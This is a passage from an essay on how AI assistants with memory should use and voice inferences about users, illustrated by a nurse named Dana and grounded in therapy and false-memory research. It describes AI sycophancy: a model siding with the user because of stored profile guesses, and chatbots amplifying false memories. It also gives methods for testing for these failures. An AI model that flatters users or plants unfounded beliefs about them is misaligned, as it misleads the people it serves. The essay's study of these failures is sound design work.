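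A model that misuses the profile might reply, "It makes sense that you're hurt. You're already exhausted, and you always put other people first. Yes, this was unfair, and you deserve colleagues who respect your limits." The model has taken a guess about Dana and her partner, turned it into a general trait and used it to settle a dispute at work. Dana might well prefer this answer, though it contains no evidence about the colleague.

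The profile could also bias the answer against her. If the system had stored the guess that she may be depressed, the model might suggest that she is reading hostility into a routine rota change. That suggestion would be just as unfounded, and harder for her to dispute.

The entry that belongs in the answer is "nurse on night shifts", because it means Dana is probably facing three nights in a row. The assistant can add that she should check her hospital's limits on consecutive nights and speak to her manager before Friday. The verdict on the colleague stays the same as it would be without the profile. An entry can reasonably change the practical advice, but it should change the verdict only if it is evidence about what happened.

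A therapist might fairly consider a tendency to avoid conflict relevant if it were well established, because it would affect how Dana should raise the matter. Here the only evidence for it is two softened texts to somebody else, so the assistant would do better to ask how she feels about talking to her colleague. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that mainstream models trailed people by 40% to 90% in accuracy at this kind of judgement, which involves working out whether and how a remembered preference should affect an answer.

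### Comparing answers with and without the profile

An answer bent by a profile looks like any other answer, so the way to detect it is to ask the same question without the profile. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models under four conditions: no user information, a profile, memories retrieved from past conversations, and both. Comparing the conditions shows which component does the damage. They also checked whether personalised answers left out options the user would have found useful, a problem that testing only for flattery would miss.

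Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, a tester could collect twenty answers to Dana's question with the profile and twenty without. Suppose the model calls the colleague unfair in five answers without the profile and fourteen with it. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The tester can then remove one entry at a time. If the count drops back to about five only when "avoids conflict with her partner" is missing, that entry is the cause. If substituting a stranger's profile shifts the verdict just as much, the cause is probably the instruction to personalise or the extra text.

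The test set also needs questions that the profile should affect. If Dana asks for dinner ideas and gets the same steak recipe with and without her profile, the assistant is wrongly ignoring the profile.

This comparison measures only what the profile adds. In Jain and colleagues' study, models with no information about the user failed to suggest any fault in 30% to 73% of their answers. To catch sycophancy that occurs without a profile, the tester can retell the same facts from the colleague's point of view. If the assistant sides with Dana in her version and with the colleague in the other, it is agreeing with whoever asks.

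An assistant could also make this comparison while in use, drafting a second answer without the profile whenever a user asks it to judge another person. This roughly doubles the computation needed, so it makes sense only for a small share of questions. The assistant's history with Dana can't influence the second draft, just as a relationship with the client can't influence a supervisor who has never met them. If the drafts disagree about the colleague and no relevant fact in the profile explains why, the assistant should give Dana the verdict from the draft written without the profile.

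## Deciding whether to tell the user an inference

A model that keeps a guess out of its answer still has to decide whether to tell the user about it. Suppose Dana asks for meals she can freeze because she is too tired to cook, and the model again finds signs of depression in her messages. It could tell her, ask her a question, or just give her the recipes. Therapists make this choice many times an hour, and some researchers have tried to measure its effects.

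### How often therapists should comment on what they see

The remarks researchers have studied most are about how the client relates to the therapist. Psychodynamic therapists call this "transference work" because they think people transfer habits from earlier relationships to new ones. Høglend and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy*, give the example of a patient who has a headache and complains that a colleague isn't doing her share. The therapist might offer an ordinary interpretation, that the patient finds it hard to tell the colleague this and the headache builds up instead. It becomes transference work if the therapist asks whether the patient has the same complaint about the therapist.

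The psychiatrist Per Høglend reviewed research on transference work in *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy* (2014). In eight studies of therapy as normally practiced, more frequent transference work was associated with worse results, with correlations from −0.30 to −0.62. These are large for psychotherapy research, where the therapeutic alliance correlates with outcome at 0.28, but the eight studies had only 14 to 64 patients each. Two other studies found no association.

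The correlation between these comments and worse outcomes doesn't show that the comments do harm, because several studies also found that therapists make more of them when the patient is difficult and the sessions have turned hostile. A therapist whose patient arrives late and criticises everything has good reason to ask what is going on between them. That patient would probably have done worse than average even if the therapist had never raised the subject.

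In an early experiment, Høglend's team tried to separate the two by varying the number of comments. Among 43 patients, those who heard roughly one comment per session did better than those who heard roughly six by 1.3 standard deviations, which is suspiciously large for a difference in technique. The team later described the study as "quasi-experimental", so the two groups may have differed from the start. The study also had no group without transference work, so it couldn't show whether one comment is better than none.

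The First Experimental Study of Transference interpretations (FEST) had such a group. Høglend and colleagues randomly assigned 100 patients in Norway to a year of weekly psychodynamic therapy with either one to three transference comments per session or none. The same seven therapists treated both groups, after training for up to four years to provide both treatments. In the group without transference comments, they made similar comments about the patient's other relationships. Raters who listened to 447 sessions confirmed that the therapists had kept to the plan.

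On average, the two groups improved equally. The researchers had also planned to compare patients by their history of relationships, and expected those with good histories to cope best with such personal comments. Instead, those with poor histories benefited more. Among these 44 patients, transference work improved functioning by 0.54 standard deviations, so about 71 in 100 who received it did better than the average similar patient who didn't. Among the 55 with better histories, the effect was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance.

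The benefit is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.08, which counted as significant only because the researchers had set their threshold for subgroups at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. Later analyses split the same patients into smaller groups. *Therapeutic Atmosphere in Psychotherapy Sessions* (Siegel, Gullestad Binder and colleagues, 2020) reports a large benefit for women with poor relationship histories and slight harm for men with good ones. Høglend reports a negative effect for patients who had both mature relationships and a strong alliance with their therapist, and suggests that when therapy is going well, such comments can be awkward or seem self-indulgent. These groups are small and come from a single trial, and he calls the findings preliminary.

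Høglend's overall view of transference work is favourable. He considers it an active ingredient "for better or worse", and he cites trials in which treatments built around it did well for people with severe personality disorders. Those trials compared whole treatments that differed in many ways, so FEST is better evidence of the effect of the comments themselves.

An assistant will rarely need to discuss how Dana relates to it, but on other subjects too, the same remark can help one person and do nothing for another, or even set them back. To tell such patients apart, the FEST team interviewed each one for two hours and had at least three clinicians rate the interview. Dana's assistant has only her messages about recipes and shifts. Unlike the FEST patients, she also didn't come looking for this sort of therapy.

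How often an assistant shares its inferences also matters. A FEST patient who heard three comments a session heard about a hundred in a year. An assistant that added one personal observation to each of ten answers a day would pass that number in eleven days.

### What suggestion can do

The best-documented harm from wrong interpretations comes from cases of recovered memory. Some therapists, especially in the 1990s, believed that patients' symptoms came from childhood abuse the patients had repressed. They told patients so and tried to bring the memories back. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 articles on people who later withdrew accusations based on such memories. One of these people, Lynn Price Gondolf, went into treatment for an eating disorder and told her therapist that an uncle had raped her as a child. The therapist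 thought her symptoms were too severe to be explained by that alone and repeatedly suggested that her parents had abused her as well. She came to believe it, and took years to conclude that it wasn't true.

Some recovered memories are true, and they can arise without a therapist. Some people have always remembered an event but recognise it as abuse only as adults. Others forget that they once talked about it. In a French survey that Otgaar and colleagues cite, 90% of the recovered memories that people had previously been unaware of came back outside therapy. A retraction doesn't prove that the abuse never happened.

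It is hard to establish how often therapists cause false memories. *Reports of Recovered Memories of Abuse in Therapy* surveyed 2,326 American adults. Nine per cent had seen a therapist who discussed the possibility of repressed abuse, and 5% had, while in therapy, recovered memories of abuse that they hadn't had before. People whose therapist had discussed repression were 20 times more likely to report such memories. But as *Tilting at Windmills* objects, the survey didn't ask who had raised the subject or whether the memory came first. A patient who arrives with a new memory of abuse will naturally discuss repression with the therapist.

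Experiments avoid that problem because the researchers know what really happened. They typically tell someone about an invented event from their childhood, claim that a relative described it, and interview them about it several times. *A mega-analysis of memory reports from eight peer-reviewed false memory implantation studies* (2017) recoded 423 reports from such experiments. It classed 30% as false memories, and in another 23% the person accepted the event to some degree. The rate of false memories rose to 46% when the suggestion included details about the person's own life and the researchers asked the person to imagine the event but didn't show a photo of it. An assistant with a user profile has many such details.

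Psychologists still dispute these rates. In 2023, researchers at two Irish universities told 123 people that they had been lost in a shopping centre as children, and judged that 35% developed a false memory of it. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reanalysed the data and found that half of those people had probably been lost on some other occasion, according to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025). On average, people classed as having a false memory confidently recalled only one and a half of the story's six main details. Andrews and Brewin put the true rate at 4%. *Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply, argues that real memories also mix fact and guesswork, and that even a low rate can matter.

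A designer has less need to know which figure is right than a court deciding whether to believe a witness, because even 4% of a million users is 40,000 people. The bigger uncertainty is whether the experiments apply to assistants, since the researchers set out to deceive and an assistant normally doesn't. The same limitation applies to *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), in which a chatbot asked people misleading questions about a robbery and kept pressing when they were unsure about a false detail, such as a robber's tattoo. The chatbot produced about 1.7 times as many false memories as a survey with misleading questions, and a week later 36.8% of the responses were still wrong. Conversation evidently makes suggestion more powerful, at least when someone designs the conversation to mislead.

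A remark about Dana's mood is very unlikely to give her false memories of abuse, but a milder version of the same process is easier to imagine. If the assistant tells her that she avoids conflict with her partner, she may search her memory for examples, and most couples could find some.

### Why agreement proves little

A client's "yes, that's me" doesn't confirm an interpretation. In the survey by Blanchard and Farber, 73% of clients admitted lying about the therapy itself, for instance by pretending to find it effective. Common motives included politeness and not wanting to upset the therapist.

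Dana has less reason to be polite to software, but people also agree with statements that have nothing to do with them. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 people play a simulated investment game and then showed them made-up predictions about their future investing, some of which supposedly came from an AI that had analysed their play. People who received flattering predictions typically rated the AI's at about 5 out of 7 for validity, and people who received unflattering ones rated them 1.2 points lower. Participants found the AI's predictions more convincing than an astrologer's and about as convincing as those from a personality test. The study found no evidence that people who think more analytically were harder to fool.

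People also compromise between their own view of themselves and the AI's. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) asked people to rate their own traits and then showed them an AI's ratings of the same traits, based on how they communicated at work. In 24% of 411 ratings, they settled somewhere between the two. One participant rated their own ingratiation 1 out of 5, and the AI rated it 4. After seeing examples of routine compliments from their own messages, the participant chose "2-3". The new rating may well have been more accurate, since the examples were real and the participant had at first taken the word to mean sycophancy. But someone who compromises with a wrong rating ends up further from the truth, and the assistant can't tell from the reply which has happened.

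A rough calculation shows how little a yes may be worth. On the figures used earlier for an imperfect detector, there is a 41% chance that a flagged user is depressed. Suppose the assistant then says "you seem depressed", and 80% of the users who are depressed agree, along with 50% of those who are merely tired and think the assistant might have a point. Among users who agree, the chance of depression is

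(0.41 × 0.80) / (0.41 × 0.80 + 0.59 × 0.50) ≈ 53%

So even after Dana seems to confirm the inference, it is still not much more likely to be right than wrong. A detail she adds on her own is stronger evidence because no one suggested it to her. For example, if she says she has stopped seeing friends even on her days off, that fits depression better than night shifts.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

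Even a correct inference can be unwelcome. To find out when, Monteiro and colleagues used a tool called the Reflective Layer to show 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chats. The tool took up to four of the user's messages from each of up to 100 recent conversations and generated an average of 411 inferences per person. Participants explored these for 15 to 20 minutes, then picked six that stood out, one from each of six categories such as interests, relationships and goals. The tool added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. One person was one inference short, so participants rated 215 in total.

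Most reactions were mild, and comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. In a questionnaire afterwards about their feelings, participants averaged 4.3 for "interested" and 1.7 for "upset". One participant compared the experience to reading a journal and thought it had revealed patterns they would have missed in the chat logs. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference, rating their comfort with it 1 or 2.

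Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. Their average comfort rating was 4.82 for the 82 inferences they found neither intrusive nor surprising, 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected, and 1.74 for the 23 that were both intrusive and surprising. One woman reacted to an inference that she might be socially isolated with "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't realised that it could be inferred from her earlier conversations.

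Participants didn't welcome every accurate inference. Of the 166 they judged accurate, they thought 23 weren't worth the system having, and they were uncomfortable with 15. Those 15 tended to concern emotional subjects, details of identity that could expose someone to discrimination, and unpublished work. Another 22 inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. A better model might eliminate those 22, but it would still produce the accurate inferences that made participants uncomfortable, and perhaps more of them.

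Monteiro and colleagues also asked how comfortable people would be with different uses of each inference. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Who would use the inference | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve later conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

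Inferences about relationships did worst whoever received them, which is a reason to be especially careful with the guess about Dana and her partner. Telling someone an inference also reminds them who else has it. One participant was uncomfortable with an observation about how she had persevered while studying and caring for someone, partly because she realised how much she had told OpenAI.

These numbers come from 18 American volunteers, mostly young and familiar with AI, who were willing to upload their chat histories to a research tool. People who would hate the experience probably didn't sign up. On the other hand, the tool chose half of the inferences for being sensitive, so a random selection might have caused less discomfort. The participants rated accuracy themselves, and Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that people judge such things generously.

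The main limitation is that the comfort ratings were about the system making an inference, not about it telling the person. Participants rated the statement "I am comfortable with the system having made this inference about me", and they had come to a research session to look at inferences. The average of 4.0 therefore likely overstates how comfortable people would be hearing such things unprompted, such as a remark about their mental health when they had asked for a lasagne recipe.

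### Six things to weigh

The evidence from therapy and from ChatGPT users points to six considerations. They don't cover cases where the user has asked what the assistant thinks of them or where someone seems to be in immediate danger, which need their own rules.

The assistant should first consider how confident it is in the inference, because a weak guess can do all the harm described above and is unlikely to help. It should judge this by the evidence for the inference, not by how sure its wording sounds.

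An inference is relevant only if it bears on what the user asked, which rules out most inferences. A model can guess a great deal about someone from a request for recipes, but hardly any of those guesses will improve the recipes.

It helps to consider separately whether an inference would surprise the user and whether it is sensitive. A user who has talked about their divorce for weeks won't be startled if the assistant mentions that the divorce seems to be affecting their sleep, though the subject is sensitive. A remark about a user's income may startle them even if they don't mind people knowing what they earn. In the Reflective Layer study, people were most uncomfortable with inferences that were both surprising and sensitive.

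Readiness is the hardest to judge. Therapists usually wait until the second half of therapy before interpreting much. In *Therapists’ Experiences of Psychodynamic Therapy with and without Transference Interventions for Adolescents*, therapists who had treated depressed teenagers stressed adapting to each patient and thought that some might be better off without comments on their relationship with the therapist. An assistant can't see Dana's face or wait for a suitable session, but it can notice whether she has raised the subject herself, and whether she has time to talk or is on her break and needs an answer.

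The last consideration is what the user might lose if the assistant says nothing. Dana loses nothing if it never mentions that she seems to prefer spicy food. But depression can go untreated for months, and she might not recognise it because she could easily blame her tiredness on her job.

The table applies the six considerations to Dana's two inferred entries when she asks for freezer meals.

| Consideration | May be depressed | Avoids conflict with her partner |
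|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 41% at best, and less for a night worker | Low, from two softened texts |
| Relevance | Partial, since she mentioned being tired | None |
| Surprise | High | High |
| Sensitivity | High | High |
| Readiness | She has mentioned exhaustion but not her mood | She hasn't raised the subject |
| Cost of silence | Possibly serious | Small |
| Decision | Ask about the tiredness | Say nothing |

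The second column is easy. If Dana later asks how to tell her partner that she is angry with him, the inference becomes relevant and the assistant can reconsider, though it would still have only two texts as evidence. The first column is difficult because the assistant has poor evidence for something that could matter a great deal.

### A threshold for speaking

A simple formula from decision theory helps to show what such a conflict depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the inference is right, *B* the benefit of voicing it if it is right, and *C* the harm of voicing it if it is wrong. Measure both *B* and *C* against saying nothing, so that the cost of silence is part of *B*. On average, voicing the inference gains

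*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

and this is above zero when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

When a mistake would do as much harm as a correct remark would do good, the assistant should mention the inference only if it is more likely right than wrong. The less harm a mistake would do, the less certain the assistant needs to be.

The assistant could tell Dana flatly that she seems depressed. If that is right, it might prompt her to see a doctor, so let *B* be 4. If it is wrong, it could alarm or offend her, and she might start to mistake ordinary tiredness for illness, so let *C* be 6. The threshold is 6 / (4 + 6), or 60%, and the 41% chance that she is depressed is well below that.

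The assistant could instead ask an open question, such as how she has been feeling apart from the tiredness. Some depressed people will brush the question off, so *B* drops to 3. But if she isn't depressed, she can just say she's fine, so *C* drops to 1. The threshold is now 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%, and the question passes.

| What the assistant says | *B* | *C* | Threshold | Average gain at 41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
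| "You seem depressed" | 4 | 6 | 60% | −1.90 |
| An open question about how she feels | 3 | 1 | 25% | +0.64 |

Therapists seem to have reached a similar conclusion without doing the calculation. *Transference interventions in psychodynamic psychotherapy for adolescent depression* found that therapists often phrased comments about their relationship with the patient as open questions, and used them mainly to get patients talking about their own thoughts and feelings.

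The values of *B* and *C* are invented, and the result depends on them. If the harm of a mistaken question were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be 40% and the question would barely be worth asking. If the harm were 3, it wouldn't be. Only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters, so a designer needs to decide roughly how many mistaken questions would cancel out the benefit of one helpful question, and can do that without a unit of harm.

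The result also depends on *p*. With the earlier figures for night workers, the chance that Dana is depressed is about 12% instead of 41%, and even the open question fails. A smaller question, such as whether she sleeps better on her days off, might still pass. It stays close to what she said and would seem natural to almost anyone who had just mentioned being tired. If *B* is 2 and *C* is 0.2, the threshold is about 9%, which is below 12%. Her answer would also give the assistant evidence that doesn't come from the same three messages.

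The most serious omission is that the formula treats every correct inference as a benefit. The 15 accurate but unwelcome inferences in the Reflective Layer study show that this is wrong. Someone may already know that they are depressed and have opened the assistant to think about dinner instead. To allow for this, let *H* be the average harm done by voicing a correct inference, including the many cases where there is none. The condition becomes

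*p* > *C* / (*B* − *H* + *C*)

For the open question, an *H* of 1 raises the threshold from 25% to 33%, and 41% is still above that. An *H* of 2 raises it to 50%, so the assistant shouldn't ask the question. An *H* of 3 or more cancels the whole benefit, so the assistant should keep quiet even if it is certain. A more accurate model therefore doesn't always justify telling the user more.

In the Reflective Layer study, participants were uncomfortable with 9% of the inferences they judged accurate. That figure is a poor general estimate of how often correct remarks are unwelcome, because the rate is probably lower for hobbies and much higher for health, and because participants were only looking at a screen they had agreed to look at.

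The formula also covers only one remark at a time. Ten questions about Dana's feelings can each pass the threshold and together pester her, so the assistant also needs a limit on how often it asks. The formula leaves out who else might be reading the screen. It also compares speaking now only with never speaking, though the best choice is often to help with the recipes today and see what Dana says next week.

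### The case against withholding

Many people will find this caution condescending. Dana is an adult and a nurse. If software has inferred something about her health, it seems wrong to withhold it on the grounds that she isn't ready to hear it. Doctors once routinely kept cancer diagnoses from their patients, supposedly for the patients' own good, and few people would defend that now.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because those doctors knew the diagnosis. At 41%, the assistant's guess is more likely wrong than right, so withholding it deprives Dana of very little knowledge. The objection gets stronger as the assistant's confidence rises. If the assistant had strong evidence and kept quiet only because she might be upset, it would be making a decision that belongs to her. A better solution is for the assistant to ask her in advance, when she switches memory on or at another calm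 moment, whether she wants it to point out patterns it notices, and on which subjects. The participant who valued the tool as a journal would presumably say yes. Her permission would make an inference less surprising to hear, but it wouldn't strengthen the evidence behind it.

A second problem with withholding an inference is that it can still change the assistant's answers. If the assistant privately treats Dana as depressed, it may recommend gentler goals or fewer night shifts without her ever knowing why. One participant in the Reflective Layer study said "that's when it gets creepy" about an assistant changing how it talked to the user, and minded advertisements based on inferences less.

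This is a real danger, but telling the user everything is a poor way to avoid it, since constant guesses would bring back the risks of suggestion. A better rule is that the assistant shouldn't let an inference steer its advice if the inference is too weak to mention. It can still make small adjustments that the user would recognise and wouldn't mind, such as explaining a spreadsheet formula more slowly to someone who seems new to spreadsheets. A designer can check each adjustment by imagining how the user would react to learning the reason for it. If Dana would be angry to learn that the assistant had steered her away from a promotion because it thought she was depressed, the assistant should either raise the subject with her or keep the inference out of its advice.

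The hardest objection to answer is that silence can deprive people of help. In FEST, the patients who gained from hearing personal comments were those with the most troubled relationships, and an assistant that avoids awkward subjects could fail the users who have nobody else to notice that something is wrong. The assistant can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by asking questions and giving help that doesn't depend on the inference. Its answer to Dana could include the recipes and a sentence saying that if her tiredness doesn't lift after several days off, it is worth seeing a doctor. That is sound advice for a tired night nurse whether the cause is depression, anaemia or the rota, and it doesn't tell her anything about herself that she might wrongly believe.

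### Checking for too much and too little

An assistant can fail by telling users too much or too little, and a designer who tests for only one failure will encourage the other. One way to test for both is to invent two users who have each sent the same three messages about exhaustion. The first works days, has mentioned feeling hopeless for weeks, and asks what could be wrong. The second is a night nurse who wants a lasagne recipe. The assistant should discuss depression with the first as one possible explanation, and give the second her recipe, asking at most a brief question about sleep. An assistant that brings up depression with both users is reacting to keywords, and one that brings it up with neither is too cautious.

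In real use, what people do after a remark is a better measure of its usefulness than whether they say they liked it, because people tend to like flattering remarks. A user who adds new details probably found the remark useful, while one who gives a one-word answer and changes the subject, or deletes the chat, may not have. The designer should also count unprompted personal remarks for each user, since an acceptable average can hide a few people who get one in every conversation.

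When a user describes themselves in a new way, the designer can use software to check whether the assistant used that description first. If Dana begins to say that she avoids conflict a week after the assistant told her so, her statement doesn't prove that the assistant was right, because the assistant may have suggested the idea to her.

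## Wording an inference and repairing the damage when it is wrong

An assistant may have good reason to voice an inference but word it in a way that makes it hard for the user to disagree. If it tells Dana "You avoid conflict with your partner," she has to either accept the description or defend her character to a piece of software. Psychologists have a similar problem when they report test results, because few clients feel able to contradict a professional who has their scores. One group of psychologists has built a method around inviting clients to disagree, and others have studied how therapists recover from a remark that goes wrong.

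### Letting the client ask the questions

The psychologist Stephen Finn and colleagues in Texas began developing the method, Therapeutic Assessment, in the late 1980s. The client poses the questions, which in a conventional assessment come from whoever ordered it. *Therapeutic assessment* (Thomas and Finn, 2023) gives examples such as "Why is anger so hard for me?" and "Do I have ADHD?" The psychologist asks what the client already knows about the answer, picks tests that bear on the question, and discusses the client's responses with them after each test. Near the end, the psychologist explains what the results suggest and asks the client whether the explanation fits.

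Sometimes the client can see the evidence firsthand. One of Thomas and Finn's clients, a depressed man in his twenties called David, had asked, "Is my brain damaged?" Thomas read him strings of digits, and he could repeat nine at a time. She then asked him to describe a recent occasion when his boss had told him off. His distress rose from 2 to 8 out of 10, and he managed only six digits. After she helped him see the incident more kindly, his distress fell to 5 and he managed nine again. One demonstration can't rule out brain damage, but it gave David a reason to think that shame was disrupting his concentration. An unchanged score would have counted against that explanation.

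*A Systematic Research Review of Collaborative Assessment Methods* (Aschieri, van Emmerik and colleagues, 2023) includes excerpts from another assessment. The psychologist tells a 28-year-old man that his scores suggest a lot of anxiety and asks, "Does that fit with your experience?" The man agrees and describes when he feels it. Another result suggests that he needs more support than he gets, and he objects that he is very independent. The psychologist asks how emotionally available his girlfriend had been, rather than insisting on the result.

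Zhou, Hanson and colleagues (2020) report in *Psychological Test Feedback* that only a minority of the psychologists in a Canadian survey encouraged clients to come up with their own questions. Users ask AI assistants questions all day, though few are about the user's own character. A user who asks why she does something has invited an inference about herself.

### Three levels of information

Finn's 1996 treatment manual, *A Manual for Using the MMPI-2 as a Therapeutic Intervention*, sets the order for presenting findings by sorting them into three levels, based on how well they match what clients already think of themselves. *Assessment Feedback With Parents and Preadolescent Children* (Tharinger, Finn and colleagues, 2008) adapts the levels for parents hearing about their child. The table applies the levels to Dana, assuming she blames her tiredness on night shifts.

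| Level | Relation to the person's self-view | Likely reaction | Example for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches it | Recognition | A run of nights wears her out |
| 2 | Modifies or extends it | "I hadn't thought of it that way, but it fits" | The tiredness seems to last into her days off |
| 3 | Contradicts it | Anxiety, often rejection | The shifts may not be the main cause |

The psychologist starts with several Level 1 findings, spends most of the session on Level 2, and leaves Level 3 until last. Tharinger and colleagues describe a mother who insisted that her son did not have an intellectual disability, although his test results consistently showed one. The psychologists had to tell her, because he needed the diagnosis to qualify for certain school programmes. She had thought the earlier findings were accurate, and was willing to consider this one seriously.

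A finding's level depends on the person who hears it, not on how bad the news sounds. Finn noticed that beginners often put embarrassing findings at Level 3 even when the client already suspects them and would be glad to have them confirmed. One couple felt relieved to learn that their son was hallucinating, because they had feared they were misreading what he told them. Praise can be Level 3 for someone with low self-esteem. An assistant that sorts remarks into "positive" and "sensitive" would therefore misjudge many of them. If Dana has wondered for months whether she is depressed, a mention of depression is Level 1 for her.

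The order is based on self-verification theory, which the social psychologist William Swann proposed in the 1980s. Swann argued that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering, because a stable self-view helps them make sense of their lives. People therefore tend to discount feedback that contradicts their self-view. Tharinger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Collins and Stukas in which therapy clients accepted a therapist's feedback more readily when it agreed with how they saw themselves.

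The evidence for the order itself is thinner. Tharinger and colleagues rely on a 1993 conference paper by Schroeder, Hahn, Finn and Swann. According to *Could the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview Hold Therapeutic Potential?*, Finn's team arrived at the order by trying different ways of giving feedback and seeing what patients found most powerful. That is a reasonable way to develop a technique, but it doesn't show how much the order contributes.

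Finn's cases show why he values it. *Assessment Feedback Integrating MMPI-2 and Rorschach Findings* (Finn, 1996) describes Harry, a 56-year-old businessman who wants to know why people call him closed. Harry believes he is just self-sufficient and has his "ducks in a row". Finn first tells him that in many ways he does, and lists his strengths. Finn then raises the depression and neediness that he sees in Harry's responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Harry begins to weep and describes a mission in Vietnam that killed every other man in his company, which he has never discussed with anyone. He later finds a psychologist to continue the work.

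The same order could make a wrong inference easier to accept. If an assistant begins with two things Dana has told it and then adds a guess, the facts make the guess seem more credible. Fortune tellers use a similar technique. A designer should therefore use the order only for inferences already supported by good evidence, and make the assistant mark where the facts end and the guess begins.

Level 3 also requires watching how the person reacts, which an assistant can't do. Before one session, the psychologists knew that a boy's father went silent under stress, so they planned to take a break if the father grew quieter. An assistant can't tell whether a user who has stopped typing is upset or just busy. Outside emergencies, it should normally phrase a Level 3 inference as a question or leave it out.

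### What the trials found

Finn and Tonsager (1992), in *Therapeutic Effects of Providing MMPI-2 Test Feedback to College Students Awaiting Therapy*, tested feedback on students on a counselling centre's waiting list. One group took the MMPI-2, a personality questionnaire with 567 items, and about two weeks later discussed the results with Tonsager, then a graduate student. The comparison group filled in the outcome questionnaires and talked with her for half an hour about their concerns. The abstract gives 32 students in the feedback group and 29 in the comparison group. The analysis covers 32 and 28, because the researchers dropped one student after an error on a questionnaire. (The paper places that student in the feedback group, which doesn't match its own totals.)

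Students who got feedback had higher self-esteem than the comparison group straight after the session and again two weeks later. Their distress was no lower straight after the session, although the abstract implies it was. Two weeks later, it was clearly lower and had fallen nearly one standard deviation since the start. Both groups felt about equally liked by Tonsager, so her warmth alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

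Students' expectations might explain some of the improvement, which they rated themselves. The counselling centre's staff offered the feedback group free testing with results, but told the comparison group that taking part would help future students. Tonsager also ran every session herself. The trial compared feedback with no feedback, so it can't show whether a collaborative discussion works better than a blunt one.

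Three meta-analyses have since combined trials of this kind. Poston and Hanson's *Meta-Analysis of Psychological Assessment as a Therapeutic Intervention* (2010) included almost any assessment with feedback. Durosini and Aschieri's *Therapeutic Assessment Efficacy* (2021) covered only Finn's method with adult clients, and the third, by Aschieri and colleagues, added similar collaborative methods. In the table, "process" covers measures such as satisfaction and the therapeutic alliance, and effects are in standard deviations.

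| Year | Studies | People | Effect on process | Effect on symptoms or other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 | 1,496 | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| 2021 | 9 | 491 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 2023 | 10 | 444 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

The 2010 analysis also gives a combined figure of 0.42, which mixes process with outcome. An effect of 0.37 means about 64 in 100 people who got feedback did better than the average person who got none, and 0.19 means about 58 in 100. That is a useful result for an average of 2.7 sessions, though Aschieri works at a centre that teaches the method.

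In all three analyses, the effect was larger on how people felt about the process than on their symptoms. That is another reason for a company not to judge a personal remark by whether users liked it.

Lilienfeld, Garb and Wood (2011), in *Unresolved Questions Concerning the Effectiveness of Psychological Assessment as a Therapeutic Intervention*, argued that the 2010 figures were too high. They counted 17 non-significant results that Poston and Hanson had left out without explanation. In a study of career counselling, for instance, clients rated their sessions in four ways, and the meta-analysis included only the rating that showed a significant effect, which was by far the largest effect of the four. Some of the studies also combined feedback with other treatment, so nobody could tell which had helped.

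### Remarks that would fit anyone

Lilienfeld and colleagues also objected that the feedback might work without being accurate. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then gave them all the same description, which included "You have a need for other people to like and admire you." On average, they rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect.

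A vague description can even seem to improve treatment. Lilienfeld and colleagues found one experiment on this, which Halperin and Snyder published in 1979, involving 48 women with a phobia of snakes. Some received a standard treatment, and others received the same treatment plus a flattering description that was supposedly based on their questionnaire answers but was identical for everyone. The women who received the description did better on a later test of how closely they would approach a snake, by 0.55 standard deviations. That is larger than the average effect of real feedback on outcomes in any of the three meta-analyses.

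Hanson and Poston defended their conclusions in a reply published the same year. Other evidence also supports them, some of which Lilienfeld and colleagues report. In most studies, people can tell their own test results from vague descriptions more often than chance would predict, and in one experiment they believed genuine feedback more than bogus feedback. But the trials in the meta-analyses didn't compare real feedback with a vague description, so they can't show how much of the benefit depends on accuracy.

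The objection is more serious for assistants than for psychologists. People accept vague descriptions more readily when they think the description is about them in particular, and a phrase like "from our conversations" encourages them to think so. In another experiment, people who received a vague description had more faith in psychological tests afterwards and rated the assessor as more skilled. An assistant could similarly earn trust with remarks that contain almost no information about the user.

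This could do harm even if the user feels better. The snake study's description was encouraging and had a harmless purpose, but Dana may act on what she hears. If the assistant tells her that she gives more than she gets back, she may start to resent her partner because of a sentence most people would accept about themselves.

A designer can test how specific an assistant's remarks about its users are by removing identifying details and asking each user to pick the remark about them from a set of five. If users do little better than the 20% expected from guessing, the remarks are too general to distinguish one user from another, even if users rate them highly.

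### Asking, offering and asking again

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that reduces the need to tell people things about themselves. William Miller first described it in 1983 for problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. When counsellors have information to give, they first ask what the client already knows or would like to know. They then offer a small amount, with the client's permission, and ask what the client makes of it. Miller and Rollnick call this "ask-offer-ask", formerly "elicit-provide-elicit".

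If Dana mentions again that she is exhausted, the assistant could ask how she feels after a few days off. If she says she is no better, it could offer to go through some common causes of persistent tiredness. If she accepts, it could mention poor daytime sleep, anaemia, thyroid problems and depression, and ask whether any of them seems worth checking. The information is about tiredness in general, and Dana decides whether it applies to her. She also knows things the assistant doesn't, such as whether she still enjoys seeing her friends.

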